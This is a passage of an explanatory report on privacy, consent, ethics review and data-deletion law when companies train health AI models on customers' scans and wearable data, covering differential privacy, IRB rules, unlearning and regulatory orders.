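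Making other facts less precise is easy but often protects privacy less than people expect. If the scan company in the earlier example replaced birth years with ten-year bands, the customer with the rare disease would still have a 73% chance of being unique among its customers. If it also removed the district, about six other customers would match her on average, and her chance of being unique would fall to 0.2%. But the model would then have less exact information about age, which matters for predicting most diseases, and the company couldn't check whether the model worked worse in poor districts.

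Less precise facts also make it much harder to connect scans with later diagnoses. In the earlier hospital example, birth date, postcode and sex gave a match probability of 99%. With only birth year, one of 20 districts and sex, it would be about 0.3%. A company can link the records before removing detail, but it then has no good way to add a cancer diagnosed three years later. If it keeps a key for adding later diagnoses, the data are only pseudonymised and remain personal data for that company. So a company that wants to learn outcomes over many years can't easily keep its data anonymous.

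### Secure environments and federated learning

A secure environment, like the one the European Health Data Space will require, leaves the detail in the data and controls who can use them. The model can learn from exact dates and full scans, and the holder can keep adding outcomes. The drawbacks are slower work, expensive computing and reliance on the people who run the system. Access controls can make it less likely that an outsider will identify anyone. But the EDPB doesn't accept that they are enough on their own to make data anonymous, so the spa would still need its Article 9 exception.

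Federated learning goes further by leaving each organisation's data where they are. A coordinator sends the same model to several hospitals, and each trains it on its own patients' data. The hospitals send back the changes to the model's internal numbers, and the coordinator averages these and sends out the updated model. The cycle repeats until the model stops improving.

Federated learning can produce a more accurate model than training at a single hospital. Dayan and colleagues (2021) used it at 20 institutions to predict how much oxygen COVID-19 patients would need. On average, the shared model's AUROC was 16% higher than those of models trained at one site. But pooling all the data in one place is usually simpler, and can be more accurate if the hospitals have very different patients or equipment.

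Federated learning does little to solve the scan company's main problem. The usual version works if each hospital has both the scans and the diagnoses. If the spa has the scans and a hospital has the diagnoses, someone must still work out which records belong to the same person, even with the versions of federated learning designed for data split this way. The model updates each site sends back can also reveal some of its training data, so many developers combine federated learning with differential privacy.

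### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect a result. Suppose *D* is a training set and *D′* is the same set without one customer. A training method *M* is differentially private if, for every pair of such datasets and every possible set of results *S*,

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*) + δ.

P means probability, and e is about 2.72. ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller value is stronger. δ (delta) is a very small allowance for cases where the limit fails. The company must be almost equally likely to end up with the same model whether or not the customer took part. The EDPB suggests a similar comparison for its third check, testing whether a conclusion about someone still works without her record.

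During training, the developer usually limits how much each person's data can change the model at each step, then adds random noise. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, an attacker who starts by thinking there is a 50% chance that a customer's scan was used could become at most 73% sure. If ε is 8, the limit is 99.97%, which is hardly a guarantee. Real attacks usually do much worse than the limit, so a model with a high ε may still be fairly safe in practice.

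Noise does the most damage when examples are few. Suppose the company wants to publish the number of linked pancreatic cancers, which was about five in the earlier example. With the standard method and an ε of 0.1, the average error would be 10, or twice the true number. The same error would hardly matter with 1,000 cases. A similar difficulty arises in training a model, because the method is designed to stop the model from depending much on any one person. Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2019) found that differential privacy also reduced accuracy most for groups with little data. Wearable datasets often have little data on very old customers.

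Differential privacy still lets the company link scans to outcomes, because the noise is added later. But the company still holds the original data, which remain personal. Tai used differentially private training, with ε values of 4 and 8, for a small classifier on top of an EEG foundation model. The embeddings revealed just as much about brain waves as before, because the foundation model itself hadn't changed. Even if a company trained the whole model this way, an embedding of a new customer's recording could still reveal something about her, because the noise protects only people whose data were used in training.

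## Research ethics review and the arguments over training without it

Privacy tools limit what others can learn about a customer from a trained model, but they don't settle whether the company should have trained it. At an American university or hospital, that decision often involves an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that checks research on people before it starts. A company can usually train a model on its own customers' data without IRB review.

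### What an ethics board examines

The main US regulation on ethics review is the Common Rule. Federal agencies first published it in 1991 and substantially revised it in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), the regulation's text in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires each ethics review board to have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. Members can't review projects in which they have a conflicting interest. The board can approve a study, require changes to it or reject it.

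Before approving a study, the board must conclude that the researchers have kept the risks to participants low and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits and the importance of the knowledge. It also checks that the researchers choose participants fairly, protect their privacy and get their informed consent.

When a company trains a tumour detector on existing scans, nobody has to be scanned again, so a board would probably spend little time on physical risk. It would look at who could open the scans, how the company stored them, and whether the researchers should ask customers for consent. The board can waive consent if the study poses no more than minimal risk, the waiver won't harm people's rights or welfare, and the study isn't practicable without the waiver. Once a study involves only data analysis, the rule normally doesn't require the yearly review that riskier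 studies get, so a board might review a training project only once.

### When US law requires review

The Common Rule applies mainly to research that federal agencies carry out or pay for. A company that trains a model with its own money is normally outside it, however many people's scans it uses. In 2011 the government proposed covering every study at an institution that receives federal money, including studies funded by drug companies, according to Ghose's *An Overhaul for Human Research*. The final revision left this out, and the proposal would not have covered a privately funded spa anyway.

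Facebook provided the best-known example of this gap. For a week in 2012, it changed which posts 689,003 users saw, to test whether emotions spread between people online. This was more intrusive than training a model on old scans, because it tried to change people's moods. Cornell University decided that its board didn't need to review the work, because its researchers saw only the results. The journal that published the study later expressed concern about the lack of consent, but noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule.

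Many universities and hospitals choose to review all their research on people, whoever pays for it. A professor at such a university who wanted to train a model on a spa's scans would have to ask the university's ethics board, though the spa could train the same model itself without asking one.

The FDA has its own rules for clinical investigations of the products it regulates, whoever funds them. Training software on old scans is usually product development rather than a clinical investigation. But if the spa tested the finished detector on people to support an FDA submission, it would need an ethics board's approval. Midjourney has promised ethics review for studies whose data are meant for regulators, but the FDA's rules would mostly require that review anyway. In 2022 the FDA proposed bringing its rules closer to the Common Rule, but it had not finalised the change by April 2026, according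 to the Congressional Research Service.

Maryland law requires anyone who does research on people to follow the Common Rule, even without federal money. In 2014 two law professors, James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, argued that this covered Facebook's experiment. If they were right, a spa might need an ethics review for research in Baltimore but not in San Francisco.

### A decision sequence for a scan company

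A company that wants to train a tumour detector on its customers' scans can work through these questions in order. The last three come from HHS guidance.

1. Will the company test the detector on people to support an FDA submission? If so, that study needs review under the FDA's rules. Training on existing scans usually doesn't.
2. Does federal money, state law or a partner's policy bring the training under the Common Rule? If not, no ethics board has to see it.
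3. Is the training research, meaning a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge"? If not, the rule doesn't apply.
4. Does it involve human subjects? It does if the researchers dealt with people to collect data for the study, or if they use private data that they could readily trace to someone.
5. Does an exemption apply? One covers researchers who record existing data without identifiers and don't contact or re-identify anyone. Another covers research uses of data that HIPAA already regulates. If no exemption applies, a board must review the project.

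Most companies that train on their own customers' data can stop at the second question. A company that can't might argue at the third that it is building a product, not doing research. SACHRP, the federal committee that gives nonbinding advice on research ethics, mostly rejected that argument in *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022). It accepted that an algorithm meant only for the original dataset might not count as research, but said that developing one for use on new people is like developing a diagnostic test and should get the same oversight.

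### How removing identifiers changes the answer

Suppose a university has a federal grant to train the detector on a spa's scans. Whether it needs review depends on how the researchers get the data:

| How the university gets the scans | Does the Common Rule require review? |
|---|---|
| The spa sends them with names attached | Yes, unless an exemption applies |
| The spa sends coded scans and agrees never to release the key while the customers are alive | No, because the project involves no human subjects |
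| The spa sends coded scans, and its staff also help to analyse them | Yes for the staff's part of the work, unless an exemption applies |
| The university scans volunteers for the study, then removes their names | Yes, unless an exemption applies |

The spa could also attach later diagnoses to the scans before sending them. The researchers could then train a cancer model, and no ethics board would have to review the project.

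The rule also protects only living people. In the pancreatic cancer example, most of the labelled cases would come from customers who died within a few years of diagnosis, and the rule wouldn't apply to research on their scans after death, even with their names attached. HIPAA protects a patient's records for 50 years after death, but it doesn't cover the spa.

The FDA's rules for device studies are stricter about identifiers. They count someone as a subject if a company tests a device on her specimen, even if the specimen has no name attached. It is less clear how far this extends to stored scans, which aren't specimens.

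SACHRP concluded that much AI research complies with the Common Rule without adequately protecting the people whose data it uses. Agencies are supposed to re-examine what counts as identifiable at least every four years, and the committee called that review overdue in 2022. But it predicted that most AI studies that reached a review board would count as minimal risk, get a quick review and qualify for a waiver of consent. If Congress extended the current rule to companies unchanged, their customers might therefore notice little difference.

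### Europe and the UK

EU law requires ethics review for drug trials and many clinical investigations of medical devices, but mostly leaves the review of research on existing data to the member states. Under Germany's model professional code, for example, doctors must consult an ethics committee before doing research with identifiable data, but an engineer at a scan company has no such duty.

The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki sets a higher standard. *Developing a Data Trust Model (Not Only) for Sleep Research* (Dressle, Riemann and colleagues, 2025) says the declaration calls for free and informed consent to the foreseeable secondary use of identifiable data. The association's Declaration of Taipei adds a right to change or withdraw consent to the use of data in health databases. Neither declaration is law, but ethics committees and medical journals often follow them.

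In the UK, research that uses identifiable NHS patient data normally needs approval from a research ethics committee, but research limited to existing data that the team can't trace to patients usually doesn't. A private spa that trains on its own customers' scans generally doesn't need approval either, unless it is running a clinical investigation of a device. European and British companies can therefore often avoid ethics review as easily as American ones, but they still have to comply with the GDPR.

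### The Weill Cornell incident

In 2026 Weill Cornell Medicine, a New York medical school, discovered that people had entered patient information into AI tools during radiology AI research without patients' permission and against the school's privacy policies (Stempniak, 2026, *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says*). The data included medical record numbers, dates of service, diagnoses and treatment plans, but no patient names or addresses.

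Weill Cornell learned of this on 6 September. It investigated, suspended the research, asked for the deletion of all the data involved, and announced extra training for staff. It published a notice on 5 November, 60 days after the discovery, the longest delay HIPAA normally allows. The school said it had found no evidence that anyone had misused the data or seen it without authorisation.

The school's rules didn't stop anyone from entering the data, but they made the use a violation, which gave someone grounds to stop the research and a duty to tell patients. Asking for deletion afterwards is weaker protection than keeping the data in a system that blocks uploads. Stempniak doesn't explain how the school found out or whether an ethics board had approved the research, so the case is weak evidence about ethics boards.

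An ethics board approves a study's plan but cannot watch every file a researcher opens. Loma Linda University Health in California (2026) disclosed that someone had accidentally uploaded a file of patient information to an outside AI platform in May, during a study that an ethics board had approved. The file may have contained record numbers, dates of birth and details of orthopaedic care.

The problem also arises outside research. Diaz (2026) reports in *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data* that the institution alerted the patients after a worker uploaded data to an unapproved AI tool.

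The Weill Cornell data lacked names but still contained record numbers and exact dates. If the researchers had first removed these and the other Safe Harbor identifiers, they could have put the same diagnoses into the same tools, and HIPAA would not have required anyone to tell the patients. Staff at a spa that HIPAA doesn't cover might not even have to remove identifiers, although the FTC's breach rule could apply if they gave identifiable scans to an outside company.

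### Whether people have a duty to share their data

The philosopher John Harris argued in *Scientific Research Is a Moral Duty* (2005) that people who benefit from medical research should do their share to support it. Almost everyone has taken a medicine that other people helped to test, so refusing to help when the burden is small looks like free riding. Ruth Faden and colleagues defended a related duty in 2013 for patients in health systems that continually learn from their own records.

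The argument seems stronger for data than for drug trials, since analysing an old scan takes none of the customer's time and can't hurt her physically. Refusals can also disadvantage other people. Clayton, Rose and colleagues (2025) point out in *Biomedical data repositories require governance for artificial intelligence/machine learning applications* that requiring consent can make a dataset less representative if some groups agree to share their data less often than others. The model may then work worse for the groups that stayed out.

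But a general duty to support research doesn't determine which projects a person should support. A woman who joins UK Biobank could reasonably feel that she has done her part, even if she doesn't help a spa. The charge of free riding also depends on people sharing in the results. If she later has to pay $500 for a detector that her scan helped train, she has arguably contributed twice.

Even if someone has a duty to share her data, a company may still have to ask for it. Many people think they ought to give to charity, but few would let a charity take money from their bank account without asking.

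### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, set out in 2004, judges privacy by the norms of the setting in which someone shared the information. These norms cover who may share what kind of information about whom, with whom, and on what terms. For example, a patient tells her doctor about a miscarriage in confidence, and the doctor may tell a specialist. Under this theory, if the doctor tells her employer, he violates her privacy, even if the information is accurate and nothing bad happens to her.

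Nissenbaum's theory differs from purpose limitation, which depends largely on the purpose the company stated. Under her theory, a notice about AI training on a poolside screen wouldn't be enough to make the training acceptable if the training clashed with what people reasonably expect at a spa.

The theory is hard to apply to a scanning spa, which is too new to have settled norms. A spa of this kind resembles a gym, a clinic and a laboratory, and people expect different things from each. The company can also shape those expectations through its advertising. If every spa trained models on customers' data for ten years, customers might come to expect it, and the theory would offer weaker grounds for criticizing it.

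Nissenbaum treats existing norms as only a starting point. She argues that a new use of information can be justified if it serves the values of the setting better than the old use did. In health care, those values include curing people and treating them fairly. On that view, training a tumour detector that local hospitals could afford might be acceptable, while selling the same scans to an insurer wouldn't be. The distinction is sensible, but it leaves open who decides what serves those values.

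### What people accept in surveys

Surveys support Nissenbaum's claim that the recipient matters. Kim and colleagues (2019) gave 1,246 patients at two American academic hospitals a choice about sharing their medical records and samples for research. Of these patients, 3.7% declined to share anything with researchers at their own hospital, 28.3% with other non-profit institutions and 47.4% with companies. In a 2018 survey by the investment firm Rock Health, 72% of American adults said they would share health data with their doctor and 11% with a technology company.

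People become more willing to let companies use health data if they believe the research depends on it. In a British survey for the Wellcome Trust in 2016, 61% said they would rather let commercial organisations use health data than lose the possible benefits, while 25% preferred to keep companies out. Mello and colleagues (2018) found that 93% of 771 people who had taken part in clinical trials would probably let university scientists use their data, and 82% would probably let company scientists do so. These people had already volunteered for research, so they were likely to be more willing than average.

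None of these surveys asked people who had bought a body scan whether the seller could train a model on it. The answers vary so much with the wording and the people questioned that a company could pick a survey to suit its plans. It would learn more by asking its own customers, and could get their consent at the same time.

People raise different concerns when they aren't prompted. Nayan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems*, sorted 6,514 Reddit posts about the risks of AI in health care. About 32% concerned human oversight, 13% concerned how developers train medical models, and only about 0.5% concerned sharing data with third parties. The posts came from medical forums, where many writers are probably clinicians. The low count also doesn't mean that people approve of sharing, since they may not know that it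 happens.

### Private profit from shared data

Some patients object to companies making money from their records even if nobody can identify them. In *Dinerstein v. Google*, for example, a former patient alleged that a university hospital had improperly sold anonymised records to Google for research on predictive models, according to *From Algorithm to Exam Room*. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that he couldn't sue because he hadn't shown a concrete injury, so it didn't decide whether the deal was fair.

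In an older Californian case, John Moore partly won against his doctor, who had used cells from his spleen to develop a valuable cell line without telling him. In 1990 the state's Supreme Court held that Moore didn't own the cells once they had left his body, but that the doctor should have disclosed his financial interest before getting consent. Requiring that disclosure seems reasonable for scans too, because a customer might be happy to help a public hospital for free but want a discount from a company that plans to sell the result.

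Companies can answer that one scan is worth almost nothing until someone has paid to collect, clean and label thousands of others. Dressle and colleagues make a similar point about ownership: doctors and researchers also help to create health data, so the patient isn't the only one with a claim. Profit can also pay for testing and approval that a university couldn't afford. These are good arguments against giving each customer a veto over every sale, but they are less convincing as a defence of not disclosing the profit.

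### Harm to people who gave no data

In the early 1990s, members of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona gave blood to university researchers for what they understood to be mainly a study of diabetes. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's ancestry. The findings on ancestry conflicted with the tribe's account of its origins, and they concerned every member, including those who had given no blood. Arizona State University settled the dispute in 2010 for $700,000.

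A model can similarly affect people whose data was not used to train it. If a company trained a model on scans from a few thousand customers and found that people of a certain ancestry tended to develop costly diseases, an insurer could use that finding against others of the same ancestry who had never had a scan.

Ethics boards have little power to consider the wider effects of research. The Common Rule excludes "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" from their review, as quoted in Saint Louis University's *Criteria for IRB approval of research*. Boards may still count the importance of that knowledge in a study's favour. SACHRP criticised this imbalance because the most important harms of AI research fall on groups. Bioethics Today's *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Clinical Research* argues that boards can't in good conscience ignore effects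 on communities.

There is a reasonable case for the restriction. A five-person hospital committee isn't especially good at predicting what insurers or governments will do, and it might block valuable research because the findings could be unpopular.

Stanford University worked around the problem by creating a separate panel. Researchers who want money from one of the university's AI funding programmes must first describe their project's risks to society and how they will reduce them. The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, and most often raised harm to minority groups, according to Bernstein and colleagues (2021). Of the researchers they surveyed, 58% said the process had influenced their project's design. This is encouraging, though the survey recorded what researchers said and didn't measure whether the process prevented harm. The panel also has power only because it controls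 access to the money, which it couldn't do at a company that funds its own research.

In its September 2026 statement *Governing neuro-AI*, the European Commission's Ethics Advice Mechanism argues that protecting each person's brain data isn't enough, so regulation should cover the whole system of devices, models, cloud services and business practices.

Clayton and colleagues describe how Indigenous nations have claimed control over data about their members. This lets a nation refuse the use of that data on behalf of the whole group. People who share a disease or a postcode would find this hard to copy, because nobody has the authority to speak for all of them.

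### Whether review slows useful work

Critics such as the physician Simon Whitney and the law professor Carl Schneider argue that ethics boards delay or prevent valuable research while protecting few people. Scott Alexander made a similar complaint in *My IRB Nightmare* (2017), which describes how he tried to study a questionnaire for bipolar disorder and gave up after a long struggle with his hospital's board.

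Critics of ethics review can point to cases such as a Michigan project in which hospitals introduced a checklist for inserting tubes into patients' veins and cut bloodstream infections by up to 66%. In 2007 the federal research office objected that the project had lacked proper ethics review, and data collection stopped for a time. The office changed its position early the next year. The checklist only reminded doctors to do things such as wash their hands, so it's hard to see how the interruption protected anyone.

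Eto, Miller, Lifson and colleagues (2026) argue that traditional ethics boards struggle to keep up with AI, leaving gaps in their assessments and delaying projects. Boards also disagree about whether a project needs consent or review at all, according to Clayton and colleagues. A group of 15 institutions is working with PRIM&R, an American research ethics organisation, on shared checklists because the existing guidance is inadequate.

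Defenders of review can reply that its successes are mostly invisible, because the harmful studies it prevents are rarely reported. But they have little direct evidence either. Abbott and Grady (2011) reviewed 43 studies of American boards and found plenty of evidence that the boards were inconsistent, but no study that measured how well they protected people.

The critics' argument is weaker for a scan company than for an emergency treatment. A company that wants to predict cancer may wait five years for outcomes, so a two-month review would add about 3% to the project's length, and it could take place during that wait. Frequent reviews of small changes to a model would be a bigger burden. Eto and colleagues propose matching the level of review to a project's maturity and its possible effect on people, which would help. An early experiment on coded scans might need only a short form, while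 a model about to be used to advise customers would get a full review.

### Data trusts and access committees

Because the law rarely requires a company to go to an ethics board, people have proposed other ways to provide some of the same protection. One is a data trust, an independent body that acts as an intermediary between the people who provide data and those who want to use it. The term has no agreed definition, and it covers arrangements ranging from organisations that hold the data to brokers that only arrange access.

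Dressle and colleagues built a prototype called SouveMed for sleep research at a German university hospital. Patients use an app to record what they consent to, and the hospital sets its own conditions. A researcher describes a project and can see how much suitable data exists. Software then compares everyone's conditions, and if they match, the researcher can download the data or send an algorithm to run on it.

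Patients rated their trust in the system at an average of 4.23 out of 5 in both rounds of testing. But only 22 people took part in the first round and 16 in the second, and some of them were researchers or hospital representatives. All the patients came through the hospital's own sleep laboratory, and people generally trust the places that treat them more than they trust companies.

SouveMed deliberately makes no decisions on anyone's behalf. If 500 patients have agreed to commercial research, it will match them with any commercial project that meets their conditions, even a pointless one. In 2019, Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence proposed trusts with a legal duty to act in their members' interests. Such a trust could refuse a pointless project or bargain over its terms, but it would need skilled trustees and a reliable income. A scan company would also have to give up control of its data,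 which may be its most valuable asset, and no law requires it to.

A committee that controls access is easier to set up. Clayton and colleagues describe AI-READI, an American diabetes dataset that includes eye scans and readings from wearable sensors. Registered users can download data for diabetes research, but anyone with another purpose must apply to a committee and sign an agreement. CHoRUS, a related dataset on critical illness, doesn't let users download the data, which would make an incident like Weill Cornell's much less likely. A company could adopt both the committee and the download ban for its own staff.

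### Company review boards

After the criticism of its emotion experiment, Facebook set up an internal process for reviewing research. Such boards can work quickly, understand the product and consider group harms that the Common Rule excludes from review, but their members usually work for the company whose project they are judging. A board would be more credible if most of its members came from outside the company and if it published its reasons and could stop a project. A company that created such a board voluntarily could still abolish it after an inconvenient decision.

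Companies can also pay an independent ethics board to review their work, as 23andMe has done for its research. The reviewers are outsiders who know the Common Rule, but the company is still their customer. In a test by congressional investigators, one commercial board approved a fake study of a surgical gel, although two others rejected it. Many medical journals ask for proof of ethics review, which gives companies a reason to seek it if they plan to publish, but not if they keep their models secret.

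### Benefit sharing

Benefit sharing, which means giving something back to the people who supplied the data, is a response to the objection about profit. In 2000 the ethics committee of the Human Genome Organisation, an international association of geneticists, suggested that companies give 1–3% of their annual net profit to health care infrastructure or humanitarian work.

Paying each customer wouldn't achieve much. If a detector trained on a million people's scans made a net profit of $20 million a year, 3% of that would be $600,000, or 60 cents per person. That money could instead buy 1,200 tests at $500 each for people who couldn't otherwise afford them.

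Companies can also share the product. When Moorfields Eye Hospital in London gave DeepMind access to about a million eye scans, the hospital got the right to use any resulting tool free for five years. That is worth more to patients than a small payment, provided that the tool reaches clinics. But neither arrangement keeps a customer's scan out of the training set if she didn't want it there, and a company that shares benefits could still leak her data. Benefit sharing makes most sense as an addition to consent and review.

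## What happens to the model after withdrawal, sale or unlawful collection

If a customer of the Paris spa agrees to let her scan be used to train a tumour detector, then changes her mind two years later, the spa can delete the scan in minutes. But the detector will work exactly as before, because it doesn't use the old scans when it runs.

During training, software feeds the model one scan at a time, compares the model's prediction with the scan's label, and slightly adjusts the weights, the millions of numbers that produce the predictions. Each adjustment depends on all the earlier ones, so the effect of her scan is spread across the weights and mixed with the effects of everyone else's.

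Simpler calculations are easier to undo. If 100,000 customers have an average body fat of 30% and a woman with 42% withdraws, the new average is

(100,000 × 30 − 42) / 99,999 = 29.99988%,

exactly what the company would have got if she had never come. A large neural network allows no such subtraction.

Most customers have little effect on a model. But if one of the five customers whose data is linked to a pancreatic cancer diagnosis withdrew, the company in the earlier example would lose a fifth of its cancer labels. A company therefore has most reason to resist the withdrawals that would change its model most.

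Companies' promises about withdrawal, such as Samsung's, usually cover a person's data but not the models trained on it. 23andMe's *Research Consent Document* excludes a customer's information from research that starts more than 30 days after she asks to withdraw. Studies already under way can apparently keep using it.

### Memorisation and membership inference

A model has memorised a record if someone can get that record, or a near copy, out of it. The risk is greatest with generative models, which produce images or text. *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who asks a model for an ordinary brain MRI and gets an almost exact copy of a real patient's scan. This could happen even if the user knew nothing about the patient and wasn't attacking the model.

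In *Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data* (2026), Dar and colleagues trained image generators on CT, MRI and X-ray images, then used software to look for copies of the training images in the output. In their preprint, they reported that the generators had memorised about 37% of the training images on average, and that about 69% of the generated images were copies. Larger training sets and smaller models reduced memorisation, while training for too long increased it. Li and colleagues (2025) studied language models, including some trained on more than 13,000 inpatient records from Yale's hospitals, and found more memorisation than earlier work had reported for general text.

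Tonekaboni and colleagues say that rare records may be especially easy to extract from a model. These records can belong to people with unusual diseases, whose data developers most want. But they also call the overall risk "poorly quantified". A realistic output doesn't prove memorisation, because language models sometimes produce near-copies of text that wasn't in their training data. A tester therefore has to compare the output with that data.

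A tumour detector that returns only a probability can't reproduce a scan, but someone may still be able to work out whether a particular scan was used to train it. This is called membership inference, and it works because models are often more confident or more accurate on their training examples. The attacker usually needs a copy of the scan. They run it through the model and compare the result with results for scans that weren't used in training.

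How much the attacker learns depends on what they already know. Suppose a test flags 10% of the people whose scans trained the model and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If the training set included scans of 100,000 of a city's two million residents, testing everyone would correctly flag 10,000 people and wrongly flag 19,000. A flagged person would have only a 34% chance of being in the training set. If the attacker already knew that a flagged person was a customer, and half of the customers' scans had gone into training, the chance would be 91%.

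Simply knowing that a person's data was used to train a model can reveal a diagnosis. If a developer trained a model only on data from breast cancer patients, anyone who can show that a woman's tissue slide was in the training set learns that she probably had the disease.

Zhang and colleagues argued in 2024 that the same test, membership inference, can't prove that a model was trained on particular data. A customer who suspects that a company ignored her withdrawal would need similar models trained without her scan to know how often the test gives false alarms, and only the company could build those. The company's training records would be much better evidence, if she could get them.

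### Retraining and unlearning

A developer who wants to remove one person's effect from a model has three main options:

| Method | Cost of one withdrawal | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining without her record | The whole training run, plus new tests | Her record had no effect, if reliable logs show what went in |
| Partial retraining of the part that used her record | A fraction of the run, rising quickly with more withdrawals | The same, if the developer kept the parts separate from the start |
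| Approximate unlearning, which adjusts the finished model | Often a small fraction of the run | Usually only that the model passed certain tests |

A company can make full retraining cheaper by grouping withdrawal requests and retraining every three months, but it would then keep using a model trained on some people's withdrawn data for up to three months. If it has adapted the model to several diseases, it must redo those adaptations after each retraining. A spa that built its detector on another company's foundation model can't retrain the foundation model itself.

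Even after a company fully retrains a model without a person's record, an outsider can't confirm from the weights that the record was left out. Thudi and colleagues showed in 2022 that training with a record and training without it can, in principle, produce the same weights. A regulator would therefore have to check how the company trained the model.

The best-known method of partial retraining comes from Bourtoule and colleagues (2021). The developer divides the customers into groups, trains a separate model on each group, and combines the models' predictions. If a customer withdraws, only her group's model needs retraining. With 20 equal groups, that costs about a twentieth of a full run. But if 20 customers chosen at random withdraw before the next retraining, they will affect an average of

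20 × (1 − 0.95²⁰) = 12.8 groups,

and 100 withdrawals will affect nearly all of them. In the team's experiments, the method was 4.63 and 2.45 times as fast as full retraining on two fairly simple datasets, but only 1.36 times as fast on a harder image task. It also suits rare diseases badly. If the company has five cancers and 20 groups, at least 15 of the models will never see a case.

Approximate unlearning starts from the finished model. A developer might briefly train it to do worse on the withdrawn scan, then repair the damage with other customers' scans. It is hard to tell whether the information is gone or only harder to reach. In experiments on language models, *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) found that models which seemed to retain 21% of the material they should have forgotten retained 83% after a common form of compression. Tonekaboni and colleagues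 note that filters that block certain outputs are weaker still, because they leave the model's weights unchanged and a persistent user may get around them.

Some simple models allow a stronger guarantee. Guo and colleagues (2020) developed a way to remove a record from them and prove mathematically that the result is almost indistinguishable from a model retrained without that record. A company could use this method on a simple model built on a foundation model, like the one Google built on SensorFM, but the foundation model would still reflect the withdrawn readings.

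### The European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024

In Europe, a customer's rights over a trained model depend largely on whether the model still contains personal data. The Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board about this in 2024. The Board concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that storing numbers instead of records does not always make a model anonymous.

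A model is anonymous only if, for every person whose data trained it, there is an "insignificant" risk that somebody could extract personal data from the model directly or get it through queries, even by accident. As with datasets, regulators must consider any means reasonably likely to be used, including by people who were never supposed to have the model. A model that only employees can open may therefore need less resistance to attack than one the company has posted online.

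The company has to supply the evidence, such as how it chose and reduced its data, whether it used differential privacy, and how well the model resisted attacks. The spa's detector might well pass if it returned only a probability. It would be much harder for a generator of realistic body scans to pass.

The Board then considered three scenarios in which a company had trained a model on personal data unlawfully:

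1. **The model still contains personal data, and the same company uses it.** Regulators decide case by case whether the original violation makes the later use unlawful too. If the company relies on its legitimate interests to use the model, the violation counts against it.
2. **The model still contains personal data, and another company uses it.** The second company should have checked where the data came from and whether a regulator or court had found a violation. A hospital that licensed the spa's detector would have to make such checks, and the developer's own declaration that it complied with the law might not be enough.
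3. **The company made the model anonymous before anyone used it.** The GDPR doesn't apply to running the model, so the original violation doesn't affect that use. The GDPR still covers any new patients' scans that go into it.

The Board says regulators can still act against the training itself in the third scenario, even though that scenario seems to reward a company that trains without permission and then shows that its model doesn't leak personal data. They can fine the company or order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If that isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, if that is proportionate. They may consider whether the company could retrain the model instead. But proportionality depends partly on the risk to the people in the data, so a company whose model doesn't leak their data would have a good argument for keeping it.

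The opinion doesn't cover the special rules for health data, and it doesn't bind the UK's regulator. It also concerns unlawful training, whereas the customer who changed her mind gave valid consent at the time. She can ask the spa to erase her data if the spa has no other legal ground for keeping it. Her request could apply to the detector only if the detector still contained personal data about her. The spa might also rely on the GDPR's exception for research that erasure would seriously impair.

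### WW/Kurbo and US model deletion orders

American regulators have sometimes ordered companies to destroy a model without asking whether it leaks its training data. The best-known health case concerns Kurbo, a weight-loss app from WW International, formerly Weight Watchers. The FTC alleged that WW marketed the app to children as young as eight and collected their personal information without their parents' permission. Kurbo also kept children's data indefinitely unless a parent asked for deletion, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*.

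Under the 2022 settlement, WW and Kurbo had to pay $1.5 million, delete the data they had illegally collected from children under 13, and destroy any algorithms derived from that data. The order covered models developed "in whole or in part" from the children's information (quoted in *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information*, 2022), so WW would have to destroy a whole model even if only 1% of its training data came from those children.

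Making a company delete models trained on unlawfully collected data is harsh, but it avoids having to prove that an unlearning method worked. It also removes the company's main benefit from breaking the law, which a small fine may not do. However, it works only if the company can trace which models used the data, and outsiders may have trouble checking that.

The FTC first used the remedy in 2019 against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, and again in 2021 against Everalbum, a photo app that had used customers' pictures for face recognition. The WW/Kurbo order was the first under the children's privacy law. Later orders against the camera maker Ring and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023, and the software company Avast in 2024, also covered models or algorithms. Most of these companies settled, so courts have had little chance to decide how far the FTC's power goes.

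It is unclear whether the FTC still wants to order companies to destroy models. In July 2025 the White House told the agency to review past orders that might unduly burden AI innovation. That December the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool. That order hadn't required Rytr to destroy a model, so this is only indirect evidence, but it suggests that a company like Interaxon is less likely to face such an order than it would have been in 2023.

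These orders also require a violation, so a woman who freely agreed to training and later withdraws can't use them. Washington's My Health My Data Act lets her require a company to delete her health data, including from backups, and to pass the request on to everyone it shared the data with. The Act doesn't mention models trained on the data.

### The sale of 23andMe

When a company fails, its customers' data may be its most valuable remaining asset. 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 with genetic data on about 15 million people. About 80% of its customers had agreed to take part in research, according to company figures reported in *Judge OKs sale of 23andMe — and its trove of DNA data* (Ruwitch, 2025).

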